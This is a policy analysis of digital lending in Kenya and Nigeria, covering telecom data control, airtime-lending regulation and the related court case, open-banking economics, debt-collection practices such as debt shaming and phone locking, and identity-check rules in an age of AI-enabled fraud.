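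These texts come from the borrower's phone, so they are not source data. Someone who controls a phone can plant false messages on it, and AI makes it easier to invent two years of plausible ones. Safaricom keeps its ledger closed, which leaves its competitors with evidence that is easier to forge than Safaricom's own records.

Privacy rules could widen this gap. Nigeria's application form for digital lenders includes a confirmation that their apps will not have access to call logs, contacts or photos. Such a rule protects borrowers from lenders who would misuse the information. But if Kenya banned apps from reading texts as well, independent lenders would lose their substitute for the M-Pesa ledger. Safaricom would gain unless the government also required it to share the ledger with a customer's consent.

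### Airtime loans and exclusive deals

Nigerian telecoms control a form of credit that may reach more people than any bank loan. A customer who runs out of airtime or data can borrow some and repay it later with a service charge. About 40 million people use the service, and the market is worth ₦300 billion to ₦400 billion a year, according to *Airtime Lending Restarts After Regulator Suspends Enforcement* (Ojuokaiye, 2026). If that figure counts the airtime advanced, each user borrows an average of ₦7,500 to ₦10,000 a year, or about $5 to $6.

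Telecoms often provide airtime loans through specialist firms. A firm the telecom rejects cannot lend to that network's customers, because only the telecom can credit airtime to them. An exclusive contract protects the lending firm from competition, so both companies may profit from it.

In July 2025 the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) tried to stop such contracts with its *Digital, Electronic, Online, or Non-Traditional Consumer Lending Regulations*. Regulation 24 bans exclusive arrangements, whether "explicit, implicit or de facto", subject to exceptions in the competition law. It also required each telecom that lends airtime or data to have at least two intermediaries within 60 days, one of them wholly Nigerian-owned. The telecom may not create an unfair advantage by giving one lender better terms than another, and it needs the commission's written consent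 to sign with a lender that already dominates the market. Companies can be fined up to ₦100 million or 1 percent of annual turnover, whichever is greater.

The regulations also ended every existing contract between a telecom and a lender and gave the companies 90 days to sign new ones that the FCCPC had approved. The commission's *Digital, Electronic, Online, or Non-Traditional Consumer Lending Guidelines* (2025) later let existing partners apply until 31 December 2025.

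The regulations leave telecoms with a good deal of power. A telecom with two intermediaries still chooses both, and it does not have to send a customer's records to a lender the customer picks. A customer can ask for a statement of her airtime loans within 24 hours, but a bank she forwards it to would treat it like any other document. The commission or the telecom regulator may order lenders to report airtime loans to credit bureaus. That would help her more, because other lenders could see that she repays. The rules also exempt financial institutions licensed by the central bank, so a Nigerian copy of M-Shwari, in which a bank lends based on a telecom's records, might escape the ban on exclusive deals.

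### The court case

The Wireless Application Service Providers Association of Nigeria (WASPAN), whose members provide services over the telecoms' networks, sued on 14 April 2026. It argued that airtime lending is a telecom service and that only the Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC), the telecom regulator, may regulate it. The next day the Federal High Court in Lagos temporarily barred the FCCPC from enforcing the regulations.

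The FCCPC says it stopped at once. But The Sun Nigeria's *FCCPC expands approved airtime lenders to nine amid ongoing court battle* (2026) reports that the commission announced the suspension on 22 May, and that its list of approved airtime lenders had since grown from five firms to nine.

On 20 July, Justice Ambrose Lewis-Allagoa dismissed the suit and lifted the orders. According to allAfrica's *Court Upholds FCCPC's Powers to Regulate Over N400bn Consumer Airtime Lending Market* (2026), the judge held that the FCCPC may make competition and consumer-protection rules for airtime lending while the NCC keeps its powers over licensing and technical matters. The FCCPC resumed enforcement.

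The judge also held that the FCCPC cannot issue telecom licences. THISDAY's *Court Ruling Casts Doubt over Legal Status of Five Firms* (2026) reports that people in the industry now question whether the first five approvals are valid. That doubt seems overstated. The judge upheld the regulations because they do not create a telecom licence, and an approval under competition law can exist alongside a licence from the NCC.

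WASPAN appealed the next day on nine grounds, set out in allAfrica's *Waspan Appeals Judgement Upholding FCCPC's Deon Regulations* (2026). Its best argument is probably that requiring firms to get the FCCPC's approval before they operate amounts to licensing them, so the judge could not both deny the FCCPC licensing powers and uphold the approval rule. WASPAN also argues that a law written for one industry should prevail over a general one, and that the rule on intermediaries violates the constitutional freedom of association by limiting whom WASPAN's members can work with.

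WASPAN also asked the Court of Appeal to suspend enforcement until it decides the case, according to Agbo (2026) in *WASPAN challenges FCCPC’s digital lending powers at Court of Appeal*. In late July the court had not yet ruled on that request, and the regulations were in force.

The High Court decided who may regulate airtime lending, but did not find that any telecom or lender had abused its position. WASPAN says the FCCPC called the association and its members a "desperate cartel" two days after the April order, but that is one party's accusation against another.

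### When one system stops everyone

Airtime lending stopped for some weeks during the dispute. Customers could not turn to another network, because only their own could credit their SIMs. Airtel and Globacom restored lending first, and MTN had done so by 8 July. THISDAY's *Subscribers Fear Fresh Disruption to Airtime Lending Services* (2026) reports that Farouk Rabiu, who works in Lagos, had run out of data and wanted to borrow some to get into a bank account. A telecom's decision about small advances therefore also cut some people off from their banks.

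A failure like this can strengthen the companies behind it. Gbenga Adebayo, who chairs the telecom operators' association, said the episode showed that airtime credit is "economic infrastructure". WASPAN warned that enforcing the regulations during the appeal could disrupt the service again. The FCCPC suspended its rules because of a court order, not the stoppage, but the next regulator to consider a fine will know that 40 million people could lose the service.

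Nigeria is now building a larger system of this kind. NIBSS, which already runs the BVN database, says its new National Payment Stack will combine payments, identity and data. The new system will replace a 15-year-old payment system. It had processed 26.55 million transactions across 48 institutions by August 2026, according to allAfrica's *NIBSS's Payment System Records 26.55m Transactions Worth N1.4trn* (2026).

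Whether combining systems makes failures worse depends on what a lender needs from them. Suppose each system is down 0.5 percent of the time, about 44 hours a year, and separate systems fail independently.

| What the lender needs | Hours a year it cannot lend, separate systems | Hours a year it cannot lend, one combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Both an identity check and a payment | 87 | 44 |
| Either of two identity checks | 0.2 | 44 |

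Combining a payment system with an identity register halves the time lost to outages, since a lender that needs both cannot proceed when either fails. But combining two registers that can replace each other removes the fallback. Nigeria would therefore do better to keep the NIN and BVN on separate systems, even if it adopts the central bank's proposal to link the two numbers more closely. The central bank also wants to let certified private operators build services around a central clearing system, partly to reduce single points of failure.

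### Does the borrower pay more?

The fees, closed ledgers and outages are well documented. It is much less certain that they make loans more expensive, because none of the studies and reports described here measures how a record holder's power affects the price of a loan.

A company with a cost advantage can undercut its competitors and still make a large profit, so M-Shwari's lower price doesn't rule out a gain from holding the records. M-Shwari charged 7.5 percent for a month in the study of its borrowers, while Tala, which does not have Safaricom's ledger, charged 15 percent for a slightly shorter loan. If Safaricom and its bank could lend at a cost of 4 percent and no other lender could do so for less than 14 percent, a price of 7.5 percent would beat every competitor and still be higher than it would be if several lenders had the same records.

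A better test would track what other lenders charge for loans before and after a record holder shares its records, or compare customers whose banks began sharing at different times. The rollout of UPI in India allowed the second comparison, but for lending volumes rather than prices. Kenya and Nigeria could make that comparison for prices if their banks joined open banking in stages and regulators collected loan prices from the start.

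Mwesigwa and colleagues' fieldwork shows only that competitors believe Safaricom's control of the data holds them back, and that they spend money to get around it. They would be unlikely to do so if they could buy the same data cheaply.

### Letting borrowers share their own records

Letting customers share their bank records with other lenders could reduce the advantage a bank gains from keeping those records closed. In the mathematical model in *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2021), sharing can make lending more competitive, but it can also leave every borrower worse off, even when sharing is voluntary.

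In their model, a bank and a fintech compete to lend. Some applicants always repay and the rest never do. Each lender runs its own test, which passes everyone who would repay and rejects some of those who would not. The lenders then make offers at the same time, and the applicant takes the cheaper one.

A lender that wins a customer has to worry about why. Perhaps its offer was cheaper, but perhaps the other lender's test caught something and it made no offer. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. It is worse for the lender with the weaker test, which responds by charging more and sometimes by not lending at all. The stronger lender can then charge more too. Its profit on each applicant, per dollar of loan, is

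profit = (share of applicants who would default) × (its detection rate − the other lender's detection rate)

A bank that keeps its records to itself can profit from screening borrowers better than a rival, while the weaker lender earns nothing. The bank's profit per applicant is the default rate, times the gap between the shares of defaulters the two lenders catch, times the loan size. If 10 percent of applicants for a $50 loan would default, and the bank catches 50 percent of them while a fintech catches 20 percent, the bank earns 0.10 × 0.30 × $50, or $1.50, per applicant. It would lose all of that profit if the fintech's test became as good as its own.

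When a bank shares its records with a fintech lender, the fintech can better judge who will repay. This helps borrowers who would repay as long as it narrows the gap in how well the two lenders can judge them. But fintechs may be better than banks at analysing data, and if the fintech becomes much better at judging borrowers, the gap opens again with the fintech ahead.

The example in the table uses the model's formulas. There are 10,000 applicants for $50 loans, 1,000 of whom would default, and no lender may charge more than 20 percent. Before sharing, the bank catches 50 percent of those who would default and the fintech catches 49 percent. Among applicants who share, the fintech catches 80 percent. However, 200 applicants cannot share, perhaps because they have no smartphone, and 20 of these would default.

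| | Before sharing | After, people who share | After, people who do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 9,751 | 249 |
| Share who would default | 10% | 9.5% | 28% |
| Average charge to people who repay | 8.0% | 8.6% | 20.0% |
| Chance of a loan for people who would default | 71% | 51% | 51% |
| Lenders' combined profit | $500 | about $14,000 | about $35 |

Everyone who repays now pays more. Those who share their data pay more because the fintech's lead has weakened competition, and those who do not share pay much more because lenders now consider them more likely to default. Of the 980 people who could share and would default, 49 refuse because they expect the better test to catch them. They join the 200 people who cannot share. In this combined group, 28 percent would default, so lenders raise the price for everyone in it. The 180 members who would have repaid now pay the maximum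 charge, although they never made a decision about their data.

Borrowers who repay were all better off before sharing data was possible, but none of them gains by refusing to share now. Any one of them who refused would look like a member of the riskier group and pay 20 percent instead of 8.6. Consent therefore protects them less than it seems to.

The worst result occurs only if the fintech starts out nearly as good as the bank at identifying borrowers who will default. If the fintech had caught only 20 percent of them before sharing, people who repay would have been paying 12.1 percent, and those who shared would then pay 9.0 percent or less. Kenya and Nigeria are probably closer to this case, because many lenders there have little more than text messages to go on. Sharing would therefore probably lower the price for people who share, but the harm to those who cannot share would remain.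 *Open banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2023), the published version of the paper, likewise concludes that sharing promotes competition when it makes lenders' abilities more equal and can harm all borrowers when it gives fintechs too much of an advantage.

In a second version of the model, a customer's transactions may reveal that she needs money today and that only the fintech can provide it in time, which lets the fintech charge her the maximum. He, Huang and Zhou show that when such moments are common, people who would repay may still sign up to share their data, because lenders see signing up as a good sign. In the working-paper version (He, Huang and Zhou 2020), they note that the number who share can even grow as the threat to their privacy grows. High sign-up figures, such as the 310 million accounts linked to India's network, are therefore poor evidence that sharing is good for borrowers.

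### Evidence from countries that share data

The best evidence that sharing increases competition comes from *Customer data access and fintech entry*, a Bank of England working paper. It found that investment in fintech companies rose after governments adopted open-banking policies, and that small businesses in Britain formed new borrowing relationships with fintechs. This supports the part of the theory in which shared data brings in new lenders. But new lenders and investment do not necessarily mean lower prices. In the paper's model of the credit market, higher prices for riskier or more private customers cancelled some of the gains. Britain also has far fewer people without accounts or records than Nigeria.

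India's UPI results are consistent with this, since fintech lending grew but little of it went to people with no credit history. They are only indirect evidence, because UPI creates records, whereas open banking makes existing ones available to other lenders.

Banks are likely to defend themselves against losing customers. *Predicting and Explaining Customer Data Sharing in the Open Banking* (2025) treats customers' data sharing as something a bank can predict with machine learning, and recommends that banks work to keep the customers who are likely to share with competitors. A bank could offer those customers cheaper loans, which is how competition is meant to work, or it could discourage sharing with slow, alarming consent screens.

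Nobody has yet tested in a weakly documented economy whether lenders treat a refusal to share data as a bad sign. The effect may still be small in India, because its network fulfils only one consent request in four. Most people whose data never arrive have probably not refused anything, so a lender can infer little from missing data.

That may change as the network improves. If half of the 10,000 applicants in the example could not share their data, and all 500 of the others who would default refused to, 18 percent of the people without shared data would default. If only 200 could not share, the figure would be 28 percent. A missing record looks more suspicious as the system works better for everyone else, and the people still without one will include women whose savings are in a joint account and customers who share a phone number.

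## What lenders can do to borrowers after the loan

A lender that checked a trader through her mobile-money account, her SIM and her phone still has those connections when the loan falls due. If she doesn't pay, the lender may be able to take money from her account, have her number cut off, report her to a credit bureau, message the people in her contact list or lock her phone. A lender that used only paper records could do very little about a $50 debt, because taking her to court would cost more than she owed.

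### Deductions from accounts and airtime

Airtel's Kutchova loan in Malawi uses the simplest method, taking overdue repayments and late fees from the borrower's mobile-money balance. Airtel can deduct only what is in the account, and Robinson and colleagues put the default rate at 15 percent. A borrower who expects a deduction can ask her customers to pay in cash for a while. Airtel can't take that money, but the cash payments leave a gap in the payment record she needs for her next loan.

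Airtime loans are harder to avoid repaying, because a prepaid customer has to top up to keep using her phone. A phone company in Haiti lends between 13 cents and $2 for a fee of about 11 percent. It recovers the money from the customer's next top-ups and deactivates her number if she defaults. An operator in an unnamed East African country does the same with loans of 2 to 32 cents, and charges 15 to 75 percent for a week.

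Robinson and colleagues put defaults at under 2 percent in Haiti and 2 to 3 percent in the East African country. The second figure probably understates the share of customers who default. Customers there borrowed about $13 each over eight months in loans that averaged 11 cents, which is nearly 120 loans per person. Even if only 2 or 3 loans in 100 are not repaid, a much larger share of customers could default at least once. In an experiment at the same operator, doubling a customer's credit limit raised the chance of default by about 14 percentage points. That is hard to reconcile with a default rate of 2 to 3 percent unless the experiment counted people instead of single loans.

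### Losing a phone number

Deactivating a borrower's phone number can do harm far out of proportion to the few cents she owes. She may lose her mobile-money account, her bank's login codes, and customers who have no other way to reach her. Lenders may also use the number to find her records, so with a new one she might again appear to have little credit history. If her brother registered the SIM, the default may count against him.

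Threatening to cut off a borrower's number costs the phone company almost nothing, and the borrower bears the harm if the company does it. Suppose 1,000 customers borrow $5 each, and 100 of them would not repay without a penalty. Sixty of the 100 have the money and 40 do not. The threat makes the 60 pay, so the company recovers $300. The other 40 still can't pay, and they lose their numbers. If that costs each of them $20 in missed sales and the trouble of getting a new SIM, they lose $800 in total. In this example the penalty does more harm than good once a lost number costs its owner more than $7.50.

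The answer depends on how many defaulters could have paid, which lenders seldom know. Borrowers' reasons for taking loans are one sign that many could not. According to The Star's *Asset linked loans gain ground as Kenyans escape consumption borrowing* (2026), FSD Kenya found that 35 percent of borrowers use mobile loans for daily expenses such as food, transport and airtime. A loan spent on food, unlike one spent on a trader's stock, leaves the borrower with nothing to sell before the due date.

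### Credit-bureau listings in Kenya

A credit bureau collects repayment records from lenders and sells reports on borrowers to other lenders. In Kenya, a *negative listing* marks a person as having failed to repay. M-Shwari charges late borrowers a second fee of 7.5 percent for another 30 days, and reports them to a bureau if they have not repaid within 120 days. A listing can cost a borrower much more than the debt, because a bank deciding on a much larger loan will see it too.

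Lenders blacklisted people over tiny sums. Kevin Mutiso, who chairs the association of Kenya's digital lenders, writes in allAfrica's *AI Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026) that millions of Kenyans ended up on the blacklist over mobile loans, many under 500 shillings (about $4). His admission is more credible because it goes against his industry's interest. Robinson and colleagues also mention reports of millions of listings, and cite a 2021 study by Johnen, Parlasca and Mußhoff for details.

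In November 2022 the central bank announced a scheme under which banks would forgive at least half of what borrowers owed on overdue short-term phone loans and report those borrowers as being in good standing. It covered about 4.2 million people, who owed about 30 billion shillings, or an average of roughly 7,000 shillings ($55) each. Not all the debts were trivial, though many could have been very small.

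The Star reports that more than 14 million accounts now have negative listings and that this shuts about three million people out of formal credit. That is nearly five accounts per person, so either most of these people have defaulted on several loans or the count includes old entries that nobody has removed. A bureau could settle this by publishing how many people it lists, for what amounts, and how many have since paid.

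Mass delisting hurts careful borrowers. A trader who went without something to repay her 500 shillings on time now looks the same to a bank as someone whose lender wrote off half the debt. It would have been better never to list such small debts, since a missed $4 payment is little help in predicting whether someone will repay a $500 loan.

### Messages to friends and family

A lender without access to the borrower's mobile-money account or SIM can still pressure her through the people she knows. Many loan apps ask for permission to read her contacts at installation. If she falls behind, the lender can tell her mother, her employer or her suppliers that she has not paid, a practice known as debt shaming. Björkegren and Grissen kept a person's friends out of her credit score, but lenders can still use them to collect the loan.

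Global Voices' *Kenyan money lending apps invade borrowers’ privacy to recover debts* (2024) describes the practice in Kenya, where organisations may not share personal data without explicit consent. The data protection office had received many complaints, but shortages of staff and money and gaps in the law slowed its response. The central bank can revoke the licence of a lender that makes harassing calls to a defaulter's friends, relatives or business associates. According to TechTrendsKE's *Kenya’s Rogue Digital Lenders Under Fire for Debt Shaming and Privacy Breaches*, the data protection office has since asked the bank to revoke the licences of two lenders that continued after warnings.

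When a lender tells a borrower's contacts about her debt, it involves people who never agreed to the loan. She also can't undo the harm by repaying. Deductions from her account end when the debt is clear, but a supplier who has heard that she doesn't pay her debts may stop giving her stock on credit even after she repays.

The Reserve Bank of India's 2025 digital lending directions bar loan apps from accessing a borrower's contacts and call logs, and Nigeria's approval form has a similar restriction. These restrictions are sensible because officials can test what an app has access to, but can hardly monitor every call a debt collector makes. They will not stop a lender that operates without approval, or one that asks each applicant to type in the names and numbers of five friends.

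Such rules constrain independent lenders more than telecoms, because a company that runs the payment system can deduct what borrowers owe it and does not need to shame them.

### Locking a phone from a distance

Some companies sell goods on credit and switch them off remotely if the buyer stops paying. M-Kopa, which started in Kenya, and Fenix did this with home solar panels. Robinson and colleagues report that the technology increased purchases in a few randomised trials. M-Kopa and other firms have since extended the method to more products, including smartphones. Mwanaspoti's *Cash-thirsty Kenyans tap 5.5m loans from digital lenders* reports that, according to the lenders' association, its members have financed phones and motorcycles that customers could not otherwise have bought.

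Locking is milder than seizing the goods, because they work again as soon as the buyer pays. It is also milder than deactivating a number, since she can put her SIM in another phone. But locking a phone does more harm than locking a solar panel. A family can still go to work and earn the next instalment while its panel is locked, whereas a motorcycle-taxi driver who gets his passengers through an app immediately loses the income he needs to pay.

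It is unclear how often lenders lock phones too early or fail to unlock them after payment. Kenya's competition authority received 355 complaints about digital lenders in the year to June 2025, up from 67 the year before. The complaints were about hidden charges, changed terms and assets seized too soon, but Mwanaspoti's *Complaints about digital lenders jump five times* gives only the totals, not the number of each type.

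### The size of Kenya's market

The number of people exposed to these methods in Kenya is growing fast. Licensed digital lenders had 110.1 billion shillings (about $850 million) in outstanding loans in December 2025, about double the 55.2 billion of a year earlier, according to the central bank's supervision report for 2025, as cited in Capital FM's *CBK* (2026). The average number of active loan accounts rose from 3.9 million to 6.74 million, though there are fewer borrowers than accounts because some people have several loans. The Star puts the number of people with more than one loan at 800,000.

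Loans outstanding are what borrowers owe on a given day, while loans disbursed are everything lenders have paid out over a period. When loans are short, the amount disbursed over a year is much larger than the amount outstanding. If borrowers owe a lender 1 billion shillings throughout the year and each loan lasts a month, the lender pays out about 12 billion that year.

Press accounts often confuse the amount lent over a period with the amount owed at a given date. In January, *Kenyans Borrowed Ksh. 109.8 Billion via Digital Lenders in 2025* (Wanjala, 2026) reported that licensed lenders had disbursed that sum in eleven months, but it is almost exactly what the central bank says they were owed in December. The bank's own July press release, *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (Central Bank of Kenya, 2026), is also unclear, reporting that lenders "had granted" 8.37 million loans worth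 150.56 billion shillings by May. This figure is almost certainly a balance too, because it fits neatly between the December balance and the 153.8 billion that the Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026) reports as outstanding in June.

Business Daily's *Average digital loan jumps to Sh16,341* reports that the average digital loan rose 17 percent over 2025, to about $126. Dividing the December balance by the number of accounts gives nearly the same figure, so the reported average is probably the amount owed per account. A typical new loan could be much smaller.

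These totals leave out bank loans made by phone, such as M-Shwari's. Amadala (2026), in *KCB rides on data to disburse digital loans worth Sh1.5 billion daily*, reports that KCB, one of Kenya's largest banks, lends an average of 1.5 billion shillings a day by phone, which would be nearly 550 billion over a year. This yearly total can't be compared directly with the balance at the licensed lenders, but much of Kenya's phone lending clearly happens outside the licensing scheme.

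### Kenya's licences

Kenya amended its central bank law in 2021 and has required digital lenders to hold a licence since 2022. The central bank attributes the change to public concern about high costs, unethical debt collection and the abuse of personal information. It has received more than 800 applications. The number of licensed lenders rose from 85 at the end of 2023 to 195 at the end of 2025 and 281 in October 2026, according to Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026).

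Licensing lets the central bank punish lenders by revoking their licences, but there is little evidence that it has changed how they treat late payers. The fivefold rise in complaints might mean more abuse, a bigger market or more borrowers who know where to complain. There were only 355 complaints across millions of accounts, so most people with a grievance probably never report it. The two lenders that the data protection office wants closed shamed borrowers even though they had licences.

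The Central Bank of Kenya's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026), published with draft rules in May, mentions gains from the 2022 regulations but also "many challenges" that remained. The draft rules would cover all lenders that do not take deposits, whether digital or not, and include a code of conduct that the bank could enforce with penalties.

An impact statement should estimate what the rules would do for borrowers and what they would cost lenders. This one has a cost-benefit section about banks that break the Banking Act, a different law for different companies, and adds that the regulations "will not impact the Public". The text looks as if somebody copied it from another document. The bank has not published an estimate of how many people it expects the new code to protect.

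Kenya has also barred unlicensed lenders from pursuing unpaid loans, according to a July headline in Business Daily. That should give lenders a strong reason to get a licence. Those that never do can no longer take borrowers to court, but they can still phone them.

### Nigeria's conduct rules and the tightening of loans

Nigeria's 2025 lending regulations, which also ban exclusive airtime deals, govern how lenders treat borrowers. Before lending, a lender must assess whether the borrower can repay, and it must disclose interest, fees and other charges before she accepts the loan. It may not send unrequested loans. It must also protect borrowers' personal information and provide a way to complain.

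In September, *Instant loans shrink as new FCCPC rules tighten lending* (Usim, 2026) reported that digital lenders were running more checks and approving fewer people, especially those with poor repayment records or unstable incomes. The article gives no figures for refusals or lending. The cause is also uncertain, because lenders had been under active enforcement for only about seven weeks. The commission had stopped enforcing the rules during the court case and resumed in late July (Suleiman, 2026, *FCCPC resumes digital lending regulations as court upholds powers*). Lenders may have spent months preparing for the rules, or they may have been reacting to bad debts.

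If the report is right, the rules are partly doing what the commission wanted. Usim describes people who borrow from several apps and then borrow again to repay them, and a refusal may spare them worse trouble. But a duty to check that borrowers can afford a loan falls hardest on people whose income is difficult to prove. A salaried clerk can prove income with one bank statement, while a trader whose sales swing with the seasons may be just as able to repay and still be refused, because the lender now risks a fine of up to ₦100 million if it guesses wrong.

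India's directions also include a gentler measure, a cooling-off period of at least a day in which borrowers can return the money without a penalty, paying interest only for the time they had it. The Mexican study of slower loans suggests that a pause can reduce defaults, although in that study the pause came before borrowers received the money. A borrower who has already spent the loan on medicine can't use the cooling-off period, but it doesn't leave her worse off.

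### The lenders' case for enforcement

Lenders argue that without a way to collect they could not lend to people who have nothing to pledge, and the arithmetic supports this. With a 10 percent fee on a $50 loan, a lender that loses everything on a bad loan breaks even at a default risk of about 9 percent. If it can recover half of each bad loan, it loses only $25, and the break-even risk rises to 5/30, or about 17 percent. A trader with a 15 percent default risk would then get a loan she would otherwise be refused. She gains from the collection tools even though lenders might one day use them on her.

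Kenyan lenders can also point to how many small loans go bad. Sacco Review's *Majority of Kenyans borrowing Ksh 1,000 or less default on loans* cites a central bank report in which 83.1 percent of loans of up to 1,000 shillings were non-performing in June 2025, and concludes that eight in ten such borrowers had failed to repay. That conclusion is wrong because it again confuses balances with loans made. Repaid loans leave the books within weeks, but bad ones can stay there for years. If a lender makes 1,000 one-month loans every month, 7 percent are never repaid, and it never writes any off, then after five years it has about 4,200 bad loans and 1,000 current ones. At that point 81 percent of the loans on its books are bad, although 93 percent of the loans it made were repaid.

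Comparing products gives only modest support for harsh penalties. The figures in the table come from Robinson and colleagues.

| Loan | Size | Penalty for not repaying | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-money agents, Myanmar | $70–3,500 | No further loans | 0.7% |
| Airtime, Haiti | $0.13–2 | Deduction from top-ups, then loss of the number | Under 2% |
| Airtime, East Africa | $0.02–0.32 | Deduction from top-ups, then loss of the number | 2–3% |
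| M-Shwari, Kenya | $1–100 | Extra fee, then a credit-bureau report | 7% |
| Smartphone app, Nigeria | $2.60–528 | No further loans | 7% |
| Kutchova, Malawi | $1.40–14 | Deduction from the account, with fees | 15% |
| Online loan, Mexico | $75–150 | 1.5% for each day late | 27% |

The airtime loans have low default rates, but they are tiny, and the company would recover most of them from top-ups without deactivating a number. The Mexican lender with the steep daily charge had the highest default rate, perhaps because it accepted riskier people. The agents in Myanmar hardly ever defaulted, but the phone company had vetted them and they had a steady flow of customers. These differences make it impossible to attribute the default rates to the penalties. An operator could measure the effect of a penalty by varying it at random, as the East African operator did with credit limits.

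The Nigerian app is the strongest counterexample to lenders' claim that they need harsher tools. Its only penalty was refusing to lend again, yet it kept defaults to 7 percent even while approving many applicants regardless of their scores. At its lowest charge of 15 percent a month, it would break even, before running costs, at a default rate of 13 percent.

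## Rules for identity checks as AI spreads

AI makes it easy to pose as somebody else, so banks, telecoms, benefits offices and websites are tightening their identity checks. Only some of the evidence from lending is useful to them. Records go wrong in the same ways everywhere, so a trader whose SIM is in her brother's name will have trouble at a phone shop or a clinic as well as with a lender. The research on credit scores and on how loans affect borrowers matters much less, because an office that checks a claimant's identity is not predicting whether she will repay.

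### Pricing a risk and refusing a person

A lender with doubts about a borrower can lend her $5 instead of $50, charge her more, or wait until she has a longer record. If it turns her down, it loses a possible customer and she can try another lender. A benefits office normally pays the whole grant or nothing. An official who refuses a claimant loses nothing, and the claimant cannot apply elsewhere.

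The two should therefore demand different amounts of proof. A lender that breaks even at a 9 percent risk of losing its $50 needs to be at least 91 percent sure that an applicant is genuine. For an office paying a $50 grant, let L be the harm of paying an impostor and H the harm of refusing a genuine claimant. The office should pay when

chance that the claimant is genuine > L / (L + H)

If refusing someone entitled to the money is as bad as paying someone who isn't, the office needs to be 50 percent sure that an applicant is entitled to it. If going without the money is twice as bad for a poor family as losing it is for the government, 33 percent is enough. An office that buys a lender's software and keeps the lender's threshold will refuse many people it ought to pay.

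The formula assumes a fixed mix of applicants, but AI can change that mix quickly. Suppose 1,000 claimants fail a check and 900 of them are genuine, so the office decides to pay them all. A gang notices and uses software to submit 9,000 false claims. Only 9 percent of the claims that fail the check are then genuine, and the office has to stop paying them all. It can be lenient only where software can't apply thousands of times, for example where claimants have to turn up in person.

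Institutions that don't lend can sometimes limit a risk instead of refusing it. TechCabal's *CBN mandates liveness checks and device limits to fight digital banking fraud* describes rules that Nigerian banks had to meet by July 2026. One caps money in and out of a newly activated banking app at ₦20,000 (about $15) for the first 24 hours. A thief who sets up the app on his own phone can steal little in that time, while a genuine customer with a new phone can trade less but keeps her account. A telecom could similarly let a replacement SIM make calls at once but withhold bank codes for a day.

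### The case for strict checks

Losses to digital payment fraud in Nigeria fell 51 percent in 2025, from ₦52.26 billion to ₦25.85 billion, according to Legit.ng's *CBN Introduces Tougher BVN Enrolment Rule*. Reported cases fell from over 123,000 in 2021 to 67,515 in 2025. A deputy governor of the central bank attributed the decline to the integration of BVN and NIN checks. The average loss per reported case in 2025 was about ₦383,000 ($280), more than five months' pay at the minimum wage. A theft of that size could wipe out a market trader's stock, so strict checks protect poor customers as well as banks.

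Lenient checks at one bank also hurt other banks' customers. A thief who empties an account needs somewhere to send the money, and an account in an invented name is ideal. The bank that opened the fake account may lose nothing, and leniency on small accounts makes financial sense for it. Regulators therefore have good reason to impose stricter checks than banks would choose, especially now that one person with the right software can try to open thousands of accounts.

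The Nigerian figures don't prove that the identity rules caused the fall. Banks may have improved other defences at the same time, and a few very large thefts can swing an annual total. The drop in cases is harder to attribute to chance, because it is measured across a four-year gap. The figures cover only fraud, not the genuine customers whom the same rules turned away. The central bank could ask banks to report both.

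### Fewer checks on small accounts

FATF wants countries to match anti-money-laundering checks to risk. In 2025 it strengthened this requirement in its first recommendation and published new guidance on financial inclusion. Its president at the time said of people without accounts that "in the majority of cases, these people are not higher risk", according to FATF. In June 2026, FATF announced that fraud would be a priority from July 2026 to June 2028, and that it had admitted the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and regulators from 83 developing economies, as an observer (FATF, 2026). Countries can expect pressure both to tighten checks and to relax them.

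One way to do both is to let people open an account with little evidence and cap what it can hold. Mexico introduced four levels of account in 2011 (Atlanta Fed, 2024). The lowest required no documents or branch visit, but customers could deposit only about $285 a month and hold about $380. For the next level, customers gave their name, birth date, gender and address remotely, and the bank had 24 months to check them more thoroughly. The Atlanta Fed considers the system a success for families receiving income support. That is evidence that people used the accounts, but it doesn't show whether criminals also used them.

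Nigeria had a similar system with three tiers. A customer could open a Tier 1 account with a photograph and basic details such as name, address and birth date. BusinessDay gives the limits as ₦50,000 a day and a balance of ₦300,000, which is less than the average loss per fraud case in 2025. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Circular on Tier 1 Wallets and Accounts* (2023) then required a BVN or NIN for every account. Tier 1 is still slightly easier to get because higher tiers need both numbers, but its low limits remain even though customers have lost most of the easy entry that justified them.

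The central bank had a point, because a cap on each account doesn't stop one person from using many accounts. Someone who wanted to move $100,000 a month through Mexico's lowest account level would need about 350 of them. Opening that many in 2011 would have taken a team of people, but software might now do it in an afternoon. Small accounts that require no documents can remain workable only if something, such as a BVN or NIN, limits how many each person may have.

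The Center for Global Development, a think tank, compared tiered accounts with electronic checks against ID databases and judged the checks more promising in the long run. That is probably right where nearly everyone is in the database, but in 2023 many Nigerians were not. Inclusion for All's *NIN/BVN Bank Account Cut-Off Impact Snapshot* (2023) estimated that over 20 million Nigerians had neither a National Identification Number (NIN) nor a Bank Verification Number (BVN), 17 million of them adults without bank accounts. The estimate uses a 2020 survey, and NIN enrolment had grown since, so the true number was probably lower. For people who still had neither number, the central bank had removed the easiest way to open a bank account.

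### Someone who can overrule the check

The central bank's circular also requires banks to immediately stop opening an account if any of the new customer's details differ from the register. The register's version counts as authentic, so a clerk cannot accept a genuine birth certificate that contradicts it. The customer may then try to have her record corrected.

The Indian evidence supports giving someone the power to override a failed identity check. In Jharkhand, families lost food when no one in the shop could do this, while Andhra Pradesh allowed overrides and leakage still fell. An override can rest on another institution's records instead of one clerk's opinion. FATF reports that Sweden's migration agency confirms asylum seekers' identities to banks online, which helps people who lack the usual papers.

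Nigeria already relies on human judgement in one identity check. According to Inclusion for All, a person can enrol for a NIN with a letter from a religious or traditional leader. The rules for a BVN are stricter and allow only a passport, the national ID card or a driving licence. In the 2020 survey, 77 percent of people had a voter's card, which is not accepted, while 5 percent had a driving licence and 3 percent a passport. Inclusion for All recommends accepting voter's cards for the BVN, which would cost the banks very little.

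Criminals can bribe or fool the people who make exceptions to identity checks, and deepfakes make it easier to fool a clerk over video. Exceptions made in person are harder to abuse on a large scale. If each official could vouch for only 20 people a month, a corrupt one could let in at most 240 impostors a year, and auditors who revisited a few of them might catch the official much sooner.

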